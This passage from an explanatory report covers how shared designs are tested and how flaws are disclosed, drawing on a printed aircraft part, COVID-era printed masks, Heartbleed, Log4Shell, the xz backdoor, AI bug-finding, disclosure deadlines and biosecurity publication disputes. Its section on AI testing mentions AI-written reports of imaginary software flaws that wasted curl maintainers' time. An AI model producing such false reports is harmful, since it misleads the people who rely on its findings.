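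The AAIB's reports do not assign blame, and this one doesn't discuss incentives, but it contains enough to see where they were weak:

- The vendor was selling at a show to a buyer who couldn't identify the plastic by looking at it. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller like this has little future business to lose. The vendor may also have been honestly mistaken about the material.
- The owner had the best possible reason to care, since he would be flying the aircraft. His incentive was fine but his information was wrong, and someone who trusts a figure of 105°C sees no need to pay for a test.
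- The LAA had the expertise to question the part, but it relied on the applicant to declare it.
- The aircraft changed hands in August 2024. From then on, the risk fell on people who had no part in choosing the elbow and may not have known where it came from.

After the accident, the Light Aircraft Association (LAA) planned to send its inspectors an alert about printed parts and to refer to the alert in its data sheets for all engine types, so that inspectors would consult it whenever an aircraft's permit came up for renewal. The LAA's *New Technical Leaflet* (2026) warns builders not to infer a printed part's properties from the name of its material, which should help others avoid the owner's mistake about the plastic. It also reminds builders to declare significant modifications that use printed parts. The LAA still depends on owners to declare their parts, though an inspector who has read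 the alert is more likely to notice an undeclared one.

### Shared medical designs in 2020

The Cozy's elbow was one part on one aircraft, but in the spring of 2020 thousands of people began printing protective equipment for hospitals that had run short. America Makes' *Assessing the Role of Additive Manufacturing* (2021), a report for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), estimates that American producers printed 38 million face shield parts and 12 million nasal swabs in five months. The first designs posted online came with no evaluation of whether they worked.

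In March 2020 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) added a COVID-19 collection, with a review process, to its existing website for sharing printable biomedical models. Anyone could upload a design, and reviewers made and tested selected ones. *Rapid Convergence* (Mack, Hofmann and colleagues, 2021) explains the four labels a design could carry, and the FDA published the number of designs under each.

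| Label | Meaning | Designs on 9 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed for clinical use | Suitable for high-risk clinical settings | 18 |
| Reviewed for community use | Should not hurt the user, but may not protect them | 28 |
| Warning | Unsafe | 33 |
| Prototype | Not reviewed, or reviewed without earning another label | 484 |

More designs had received a warning than had passed review for clinical use. The prototype label was the least helpful, because reviewers who found a design inadequate but not dangerous gave the designer private feedback and left the label unchanged. Someone downloading a prototype couldn't tell whether it had been found inadequate or had never been reviewed. Mack and colleagues calculate that 81.3 percent of the 623 designs submitted by the end of 2020 were never reviewed. The true figure may be lower, since the FDA says reviewers went through hundreds of prototypes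 to arrive at the first 18 clinical designs.

The exchange's reviewers couldn't keep up with the uploads. Most were face shields, masks and straps, and many were slight variations on an existing design, adjusted for a different printer or fit. Altering a file costs almost nothing, but each altered file needed its own review. In July the exchange stopped considering ordinary face shields and ear-savers. Mack and colleagues suggest requiring people to say what they changed, so that reviewers can handle small updates quickly.

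By June, three designs accounted for about half of the 96,000 downloads. Two of the three came from the Veterans Health Administration, the government health system whose staff did the testing. A reviewer with limited time can therefore cover much of the actual use by focusing on the most popular files.

Even after a file was approved, whoever downloaded it did the printing. America Makes notes that the clinical designs were appropriate only "when fabricated with the specified printer and materials". The exchange had recorded 145 confirmed builds by June, a tiny number compared with the downloads, so its records can't have shown much about what people were making.

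Tests of printed masks had mixed results. *A systematic review of passing fit testing of the masks and respirators* describes three flexible prototypes that failed to fit four people's faces. Another design leaked where the mask met the filter and along its thin sealing edge, and its testers ruled it out for clinical use. Respirators made to fit each wearer did better. In *Personalised 3D printed respirators for healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 44 of 50 people passed a fit test with a personalised respirator and 38 with a standard one, a difference that could be due to chance. Five people passed with the standard respirator but failed with the printed one, so a hospital would still have to test each wearer.

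According to *Integrated 3D printing solution to mitigate shortages of airway consumables*, one non-profit scheme validated 26 of 33 devices under a quality standard for medical devices before publishing the design files with printing specifications. It also organised supply through 59 companies, which made 22,135 items for hospitals to order. The scheme took longer to set up than an open website, but its organisers knew who was making the parts and what instructions those makers had.

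### Approving the process and the site

Aviation regulators have long approved production separately from design. In the United States, a type certificate covers an aircraft's design, a production certificate covers a manufacturer's ability to keep making aircraft that match that design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

For printed parts, the approved process can include the printer. *Variability of Additive Manufacturing Processes Part 5* describes a set-up for aircraft interiors with a particular machine configuration, a certified plastic and fixed settings. The test data had to come from three batches of the plastic so that they would also reflect differences in the material.

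*Assessing the Reproducibility of IN718 Parts on Similar L-PBF Systems* (Paul, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) summarises a three-stage standard that manufacturers of metal parts can follow. Installation qualification checks that the machine is set up correctly. Operation qualification checks that it can make acceptable parts consistently. Performance qualification checks that the product meets its specification.

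Paul and colleagues applied these checks to three laser printers of the same model and made the same nickel-alloy parts on each. Average strengths differed by only about 20 MPa, and they also tested the metal under repeated loads of up to 875 MPa. They suspect that the remaining differences came less from the printers than from the powder and finishing, because one machine's parts were heat-treated at a different site. This is much better than the fourfold spread among desktop printers, though it comes from well-maintained industrial machines of a single model. Consistent results are harder to get across many sites. In *Large‐scale interlaboratory study along the entire process chain*, Kuşoğlu, Garg and colleagues had 32 institutions print under shared protocols and still describe consistent results as a challenge.

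Since July 2025, the UK has had a version of site approval for point-of-care medicines, which have to be made at or near the patient, for instance because they expire within hours. The regulator licenses a control site, which supervises the places where staff make the product and keeps a master file on the process and the locations. A hospital added to the file doesn't need its own manufacturing licence. The same arrangement might suit a network of print farms.

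Checking that a printer makes a part properly wouldn't suit someone making a single copy at home, because the check is a fixed cost that only a larger operation, such as a print farm, can spread over many copies. Designers can reduce the need for such checks by making parts stronger than necessary, so that even a poor print will hold. Extra plastic is cheap, and the designer has to work out the safety margin only once. The extra strength won't help if someone uses a plastic that softens at half the expected temperature.

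### Bad designs and bad prints

Engineers distinguish design defects, which are present in every copy, from manufacturing defects, which affect one copy or batch. Product liability law uses a similar distinction when deciding who pays. Suppose 10,000 people print a bracket. If one print in 1,000 comes out too weak, ten people have a dangerous bracket. If the designer made a wall too thin, all 10,000 people do, and a cold week might break hundreds of the brackets at once.

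Testing a bracket's design before release is a good way to find a wall that is too thin, but it doesn't protect people whose copies are printed badly. If a bracket breaks after release because the wall is too thin, everyone else with the same design can stop using theirs. Other users learn very little from a break caused by a damp spool of plastic.

The Cozy's elbow seems to have had both kinds of defect. The missing aluminium tube was a design defect, and any other elbow made from the same file would have lacked it too. The plastic was probably a manufacturing defect, if the designer meant the part to be ABS. The distinction is less clear when a design works only if the print is nearly perfect. A designer who knows that people will use cheap home printers should arguably treat those printers' ordinary faults as part of the design problem.

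Engineered microbes complicate the distinction further because they copy themselves and sometimes make mistakes. Unlike a badly printed bracket, a mutated cell passes its defect on to its copies. If the mutation disables a safety feature that was slowing the cell's growth, its descendants may outgrow the original strain. A manufacturing defect in one cell can then become the design of most of the population, and tests on the original strain no longer apply to those cells.

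## What does open-source software show about testing shared designs?

Software is the best precedent for objects that are cheap to copy, because people have been copying it at almost no cost for decades. Open-source software is the closest match to a shared design file. Anyone may read, change and pass on its source code, the text that programmers write. Testing is also more worthwhile for software than for printed parts, because one test covers every copy of a program.

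### The many-eyes claim

The usual argument for trusting open code is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which the programmer Eric Raymond called Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. *Increased security through open source* (2008) sets out the reasoning. Different users find different bugs, so more users find more of them. Users can fix a bug without waiting for the original developer, and developers are more careful when they know strangers will read their code. In the *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), 59 percent of about 4,500 respondents thought open-source software was generally more secure than closed software, and under 7 percent thought it was less secure.

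Varian's model of free riding is less encouraging because it predicts that extra users add no testing. Three famous failures give some idea of how much review popular code gets.

| | Heartbleed (2014) | Log4Shell (2021) | xz backdoor (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | Log4j, which records what a program does | XZ Utils, which compresses files |
| Maintainers | A handful of volunteers, only one full-time | Volunteers at a non-profit foundation | One unpaid volunteer, later joined by the attacker |
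| Users | 24–55% of popular encrypted websites | Thousands of other software packages | Nearly 30,000 Linux packages |
| Time from release or acceptance to discovery | 2 years | 8 years | 5 weeks |
| Who found it | Security specialists at two companies | A security engineer at Alibaba | A Microsoft developer looking into slow logins |

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL has a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The faulty version didn't check the stated length against the actual length. Someone could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was stored next to them in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

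*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) found that at least 44 of the 100 most visited websites had been vulnerable to the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL. *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2025) reports that researchers estimated a security audit costing about $100,000 would have caught the bug. Any of the companies running those sites could probably have afforded one, but OpenSSL received only $2,000 a year in donations. After the bug became public, the web company Cloudflare alone paid $400,000 a month for the bandwidth to distribute lists of cancelled security certificates.

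A large user may test a shared design out of self-interest, like the hospital that planned to print 6,000 copies. This eventually happened with OpenSSL. Google's own site was vulnerable, and a Google employee was one of the two people who discovered the bug, but the discovery took two years. One reason may be that nobody knew to look in OpenSSL. Cox counts 137 separate modules in one fairly small program. Auditing them all at $100,000 each would cost $13.7 million, and any update could bring new bugs. The OpenSSL audit looks like such a bargain partly because we now know where the bug was.

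### Log4Shell

Log4j's flaw came from a feature that an outside contributor proposed in 2013. The feature let Log4j fetch information from other computers while recording text. An attacker who got a program to record the right text could make it download and run the attacker's code. In the game Minecraft, an attacker could do this by sending a chat message.

The maintainers had reviewed the feature before accepting it, and the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, had an established process for approving new code. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, concludes that a focused review by someone with enough security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers didn't have the resources for one. Log4j's developers also told the inquiry that automated security testing would have missed the flaw.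 Expert review would therefore have helped more than additional users.

One US government department spent 33,000 hours, more than sixteen years of full-time work for one person, protecting its own networks from the flaw in Log4j. None of that time went to the review that Log4j had lacked.

### The xz backdoor

The XZ Utils flaw was deliberate. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to XZ Utils in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. Collin reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project", but gradually gave Jia Tan control.

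In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to run commands on other people's machines. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, used XZ Utils. The attacker had disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The lines that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed them.

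Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains how he found the backdoor. He noticed that remote logins were using too much computing power, and measured them at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who says he isn't a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ Utils. Public code helped him only after the delay had made him suspicious. The backdoor had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux, so the clean-up was fairly small. Debian returned to an older version of XZ Utils and stopped building software while it rebuilt its machines.

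Cox guesses that the attack on XZ Utils cost up to about $2 million, including two years of a competent engineer's time, which would make the attacker the project's best-funded contributor.

### The case for open code

Closed software fails too, so these cases don't prove that open code gets worse testing. Records in the US National Vulnerability Database up to the start of 2009 cover 17 widely used programs, including browsers, databases and operating systems. The typical flaw scored 5.7 out of 10 for severity in the open programs and 6.8 in the closed ones, but with so few programs the difference could be due to chance.

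Other evidence is mixed. *Increased security through open source* cites a finding that fixes for open programs come out almost twice as fast. LinuxInsider reports that Sam Ransbotham of Boston College found that attackers exploit flaws in open programs sooner and more widely. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) cites a study in which more collaboration was associated with more vulnerabilities, though this may simply be because big, popular programs tend to have more of both.

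Code can also improve with age. *Economics* reports that people disclosed fewer new flaws in the core of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, over the course of a six-year study. Still, the median flaw in the original code lasted at least 2.6 years. All these studies can count only the flaws that someone has found, so a program that nobody examines will look flawless.

The many-eyes claim is therefore partly right. Publishing code lets outsiders review it, which is valuable when someone has a reason to, but people don't gain a reason to review code just because it is popular.

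After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pool money for important projects. The initiative later became the Open Source Security Foundation. Cox calls it an important step forward but thinks the funding problem remains unsolved. Log4j's flaw lasted seven years after the initiative began, and XZ Utils was still a hobby project in 2022. A fund has to choose which of thousands of projects to help, and XZ Utils would have been easy to overlook because it was stable and needed little work.

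### Cheap AI testing

AI has made it much cheaper to look for flaws. In 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix bugs in open-source code. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $150 per task. That is far less than the $100,000 for a full audit, though a task is also much smaller.

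AI now helps find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. It also reports that 100,000 vulnerabilities were publicly disclosed across all software in 2026, and that attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them.

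Someone has to deal with the bug reports that testing produces. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source download tool curl, ended its rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were wasting the team's time. Genuine reports can take even longer, since a maintainer has to write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as it is at exploiting them.

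Users then have to install the fix. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press story that quotes Cappos, describes a week in November 2026 when failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA). The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

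The NSA outage has the clearest connection with AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The director of national intelligence said that some systems, including some at the NSA, failed to restart after organisations patched those flaws. The evidence linking the other outages to AI is weaker. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. In the Reuters report published by The Straits Times, a security executive said that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without the full testing cycle. If he is right, finding flaws faster has left less time to test the repairs.

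If AI cut the price of the $50,000 test from the earlier sections to $500, a designer who charges $2 a copy would have a reason to test a design that sells more than 275 copies a year, instead of 27,500. Anyone planning to make more than 50 copies for their own use would gain enough from the test to pay for all of it themselves. In software, AI has probably made up much of the shortfall in finding flaws. It has done less to relieve the shortage of people to fix them, and attackers can use the same tools to find flaws.

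### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies that sell software and connected devices responsible for much of this work. It places fewer obligations on the people who supply open-source code.

| Who | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, which sells the product under its own name | Assess risks, check and list components, fix flaws, provide free security updates (usually for at least five years), report exploited flaws | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
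| Open-source steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to code meant for commercial use | Have a security policy, cooperate with regulators, report exploited flaws in projects it helps to develop | None |
| Volunteer who contributes code and makes no money from it | None | None |

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents. These reporting rules cover products already on the market. Most of the manufacturers' other duties, including providing updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

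The Act requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to tell whoever maintains it, and to share any fix it has written. This should reduce free riding, because a company that repairs its own copy of a library will have to offer the repair to everyone else who uses it. It also places the cost on firms that earn money from the code and can afford to pay, whereas fining someone like Collin would mostly have persuaded him to stop sharing. Regulators have had the reports for less than three months, so it is too early to tell whether these rules make software safer.

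The Act covers a 3D printer that connects to a network, but not a plastic bracket that comes out of it.

### Patches and recalls

Physical designs will probably have the same trouble attracting reviewers, and their designers may be as short of time and money as Collin was. Testing brackets also means breaking some, which AI can't do for $150. An attacker could also take over a popular design and make one wall slightly too thin.

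Some software defences would also work for design files. Cox describes a database that stores a digital fingerprint of every public module in the Go programming language, so that a programmer's computer can detect an altered copy. A design website could publish the fingerprint of the file that a laboratory tested. This would protect people from a tampered file, though not from errors in printing.

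Patching is the open-source practice that is hardest to apply to physical goods. Once a maintainer has corrected a program, every user can install the correction for almost nothing, and many programs install it automatically. But correcting a design file protects only people who haven't yet made the object. Everyone else has to learn about the problem, find the object, throw it away and make another.

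Even software owners don't all fix a flaw after it is announced. Durumeric and colleagues found that the 500 most popular websites had fixed Heartbleed within 48 hours, but progress on other sites stalled after about two weeks. Between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable at the start, and 3 percent still were nearly two months after the announcement, which means roughly nine in ten of the vulnerable sites had fixed the problem. The Cyber Safety Review Board expects vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

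Part of the difficulty was that nobody had a list of Log4j's users, and many organisations didn't know they used it. For Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues could make a list by scanning the internet for vulnerable servers. They emailed some operators first and others later, and patching was 47 percent higher in the first group. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had known about Heartbleed before the email. They most often explained that they had missed the servers that were still vulnerable or didn't control them.

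Nobody can search every home for copies of a bracket. A print farm can contact its customers, and the Light Aircraft Association can reach aircraft owners when their permits come up for renewal. A design website might message everyone who downloaded a file while logged in, but it wouldn't reach someone who got the file from a friend or bought the finished object at an air show.

Repeated corrections are also harder with physical goods. Log4j's maintainers released four upgrades between 10 and 28 December 2021 as people found more flaws. Many users complained of fatigue, even though they only had to install software. Few people would print and fit a new bracket four times in three weeks.

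Publicizing a flaw is usually less dangerous for physical objects than for software. Attackers began trying to exploit Heartbleed within a day of its announcement, which put every unpatched server in more danger. A weak bracket usually fails by chance, so announcing the weakness doesn't make it more likely to fail. There are exceptions, such as a printed lock that anyone can open once they know the trick.

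Testing before release is worth more for physical objects than for software because recalls reach fewer people than patches. Suppose 10,000 people have copied an untested design when someone discovers a serious flaw, before anyone is hurt. If nobody acted, the expected harm would be $10 per copy, or $100,000 in total. If the design is a program and 90 percent of users install a fix in time, $10,000 of expected harm remains, so a $50,000 test would have cost more than it saved. If the design is a bracket and only 30 percent of owners hear the warning and replace it, $70,000 remains, so the test would have been worth its cost.

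## When does publishing a design or its flaws make people safer?

A public warning about a flaw also alerts anyone who wants to exploit it. This hardly matters for a weak bracket but can matter a great deal for a web server or a virus. Software researchers usually give the maker time to repair a flaw before publishing it. Biosecurity experts have come to accept that some findings should stay private, though in their two best-known disputes the findings became public anyway.

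### Deadlines in software

In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) calls the modern version of this view "security by transparency". Kerckhoffs's argument is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't settle how soon to publish a flaw that nobody has fixed.

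Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw publishes all the details immediately, which puts pressure on the vendor but leaves users exposed until a fix arrives. The alternative is coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the vendor privately and the vendor decides when to go public. Google's researchers followed this approach for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding unknown flaws, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Vendors saw no urgency while a flaw was secret, even though attackers were regularly finding the same flaws.

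Project Zero now gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it and then publishes the details. If no fix is ready or nearly ready, it publishes at the deadline. By July 2025 vendors had met the deadline for 95.5 percent of flaws, and one vendor was responding 40 percent faster than before. Some of that improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported, because Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

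Delaying full disclosure of a flaw seems to protect people. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks then spread faster and reached more targets.

AI is now shortening the delay between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will usually withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch. But attackers can often work out a flaw by studying its patch, and PentesterLab (2026) argues that AI has made this much easier. It suggests that maintainers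 may need to disguise security fixes as routine clean-ups, which is in tension with the transparency expected of open source.

In a milder change, Project Zero now names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). A design website could similarly tell people to stop using a part made from a suspect file while the designer works out what is wrong with it.

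### Bird flu and horsepox

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended leaving out details that would let others make such a virus. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the board also worried that other laboratories might start working with the viruses after reading the papers and have an accident.

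The authors then revised their papers, and in March 2012 the board changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did enable misuse, and that the benefits were unlikely to arrive soon because existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

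The director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the majority's advice (Collins, 2012). Part of the disagreement had been about what the virus could do. The journal *Science* said in a statement that the revised paper would make clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air (CIDRAP, *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*).

The whole board agreed that scientists needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Without one, scientists could not keep the details from terrorists without also withholding them from most health officials.

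A similar dispute arose in 2017, after researchers at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Several people in science and public health wrote to the publisher asking it not to publish the paper, but it appeared in January 2018. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign wiped it out. Only two laboratories officially hold smallpox virus. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) objected that the paper made it easier to get around that restriction. He also doubted that the experiment was necessary, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a horsepox strain and said it would have shared it.

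Two of the researchers, Noyce and Evans (2018), defended the work in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They argued that talented scientists could already piece the method together from earlier papers, while anyone without advanced training and a well-equipped laboratory would fail even with instructions. They had asked four Canadian federal agencies to review the original paper before publication. Thiel (2018), who edited that paper for the journal, also thought it made no major difference to the chance of smallpox returning.

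This defence leaves out people who are skilled enough to use a paper but not to do the work without it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" and expect publication to make the most difference there. Some people may have been in this zone for horsepox. Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the World Health Organization's smallpox research committee, as saying that the horsepox paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do.

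The benefits were also disputed. Noyce and Evans hoped that horsepox might make a safer smallpox vaccine, and argued that better tools for building viruses could help fight cancer and malaria. Koblentz (2018) considered the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) described the horsepox paper as an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spreads. News coverage added to the hazard by explaining the implications to people who would never have read a virology journal. Esvelt doesn't always favour secrecy. He and his colleagues had earlier developed a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. They consulted experts, who agreed that misuse would be difficult because a gene drive spreads slowly, is easy to detect,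 and can be overwritten by another one. They then published the idea and called for laboratory safeguards.

Inglesby and Esvelt both want risky experiments reviewed before they begin. By the time a paper reaches a journal, many people have already read it, and if some journals refuse to publish it, another may accept it.

### What decides whether publishing helps

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to reconcile two slogans: the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime poster's "loose lips sink ships". The model sorts disclosures into four cases, according to how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

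| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: publishing makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, and try not to tell attackers |

Secrecy works best against an attacker who gets only one try. Swire (2001), in an earlier draft, uses the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next one will walk around it, especially if the first has posted its location online. Attackers can probe popular software thousands of times with little effort, so they tend to find its flaws whether or not anyone publishes them.

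Swire posted the 2004 paper to the Full Disclosure mailing list, where the security specialist Aitel (2004) told him to consider not publishing it. Aitel objected that computer and physical security are fundamentally different, since people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone hacks their computer. This difference makes secrecy about software flaws riskier, because a vendor can't be sure that attackers aren't already using them.

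Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether an effective defence exists, what it costs, and whether it will reach the people who need it. They also ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the published information anyway. Their example of a flaw without a good fix is a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, which a computer security researcher published in 2003. There was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

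A simple calculation combines most of these factors. Suppose attackers will exploit a flaw with probability q if nobody publishes it and with probability a if someone does. Suppose also that publication leads a share f of users to fix the flaw before an attack, while without it nobody fixes anything. Publishing then reduces the expected harm if

a(1 − f) < q

If publication makes an attack certain but 90 percent of users install a patch in time, publishing helps when the chance of an attack without it was above 10 percent. For a printed lock that only 30 percent of owners would replace, that chance would have to be above 70 percent. For a bracket that breaks by accident, publication doesn't change the risk to owners who ignore it, so a warning helps if even one owner acts on it. If there is no fix, publishing can't reduce the harm.

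Delaying publication to allow time for repairs raises f before the details come out, which improves the odds that publishing makes people safer. But it also leaves users exposed for longer to attackers who already know about the flaw. If AI helps attackers find more flaws for themselves, q rises and a long delay is harder to justify.

The table compares four kinds of information on the same questions. The first two columns cover revealing a flaw, and the last two cover publishing something that people could use to cause harm.

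| | Software bug | Weak printed bracket | Gun file | Pathogen sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders act on it? | Yes, by writing a patch | Yes, by replacing the bracket | Hardly, since knowing a gun's design doesn't stop a bullet | Sometimes, by developing tests, vaccines or surveillance |
| How fast, and at what cost? | Often within weeks, at almost no cost per copy | Within days, for the price of a new part | No quick or cheap defence | Months or years for a vaccine, and for some viruses there is none |
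| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Rarely relevant, because few people attack brackets | A skilled designer could make one, but most people who print guns probably couldn't | A few experts might, depending on the pathogen |
| Does a fix reach everyone? | Most users, many of them automatically | Only owners who hear the warning | There is no fix to send | Slowly and unevenly |
| Closest case in Swire's model | Information sharing until there is a patch, then open source | Open source | Military | Usually public domain or information sharing, occasionally military |

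Designers and websites should publish a weak bracket's flaw as soon as they have good evidence of it. Swire finds that open disclosure is most useful when there are many users, the warning can't be limited to well-meaning ones, and nobody can order them to act. These conditions closely fit the people who have downloaded a bracket.

Publishing a gun file mostly helps people who want a gun, whatever their reason, and some governments have responded by restricting the files. The pathogen column is the hardest to fill in because most sequences are harmless to publish and useful to medicine, but a few could contribute to a pandemic.

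People who publish risky work often argue that someone else would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask which decision they would want their whole field to adopt. That rule is sensible for a journal or a funder, but a researcher who follows it alone may achieve little, which is another reason to review experiments before they start.

### When a design is enough to cause a catastrophe

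In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Publishing the design would then come close to giving everyone the means of mass killing. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Secrecy would probably fail in that world. A scientist who discovered the method could persuade colleagues to stop their research only by explaining why, which would spread the secret. Even if nobody leaked it, physicists in other countries would eventually find it themselves. Governments would have to control the materials or watch everyone who might use them.

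Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

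The difficulty of making things limits how many people could cause mass death. If one person in 10 million wanted to do so, there would be 800 such people in a world of 8 billion. If only one person in 10,000 had the necessary skill and equipment, and these were unrelated to motive, the expected number who could act would be 0.08. Cheaper manufacturing and better instructions could raise that number towards 800.

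The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases, citing the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. The lack of a measured trend is a good reason not to claim that the danger is already here. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a single discovery could enable small groups to do more damage without any trend beforehand.

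Preventing this kind of discovery could also be dangerous. Bostrom thinks full protection would require constant worldwide surveillance, and a government with that power could do enormous harm. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone. That would create a chokepoint, a step in production that few can avoid, which makes control practical. Noyce and Evans similarly want governments to regulate the products of a technology, because they think attempts to hold back the technology itself always fail. Controls like these depend on the object being harder to copy than its design, which is still true of viruses and nearly everything else.

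### Biological data and open models

The latest debate is about the data that AI systems learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority of data would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The highest level covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural versions. For the most sensitive levels, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a safety check could leave. This would supply much of what the NSABB found missing in 2012.

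There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on the missing kind of data, and its predictions improved. So leaving data out of a model protects people only while the data is hard to get. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from freely available data, the levels would need revising.

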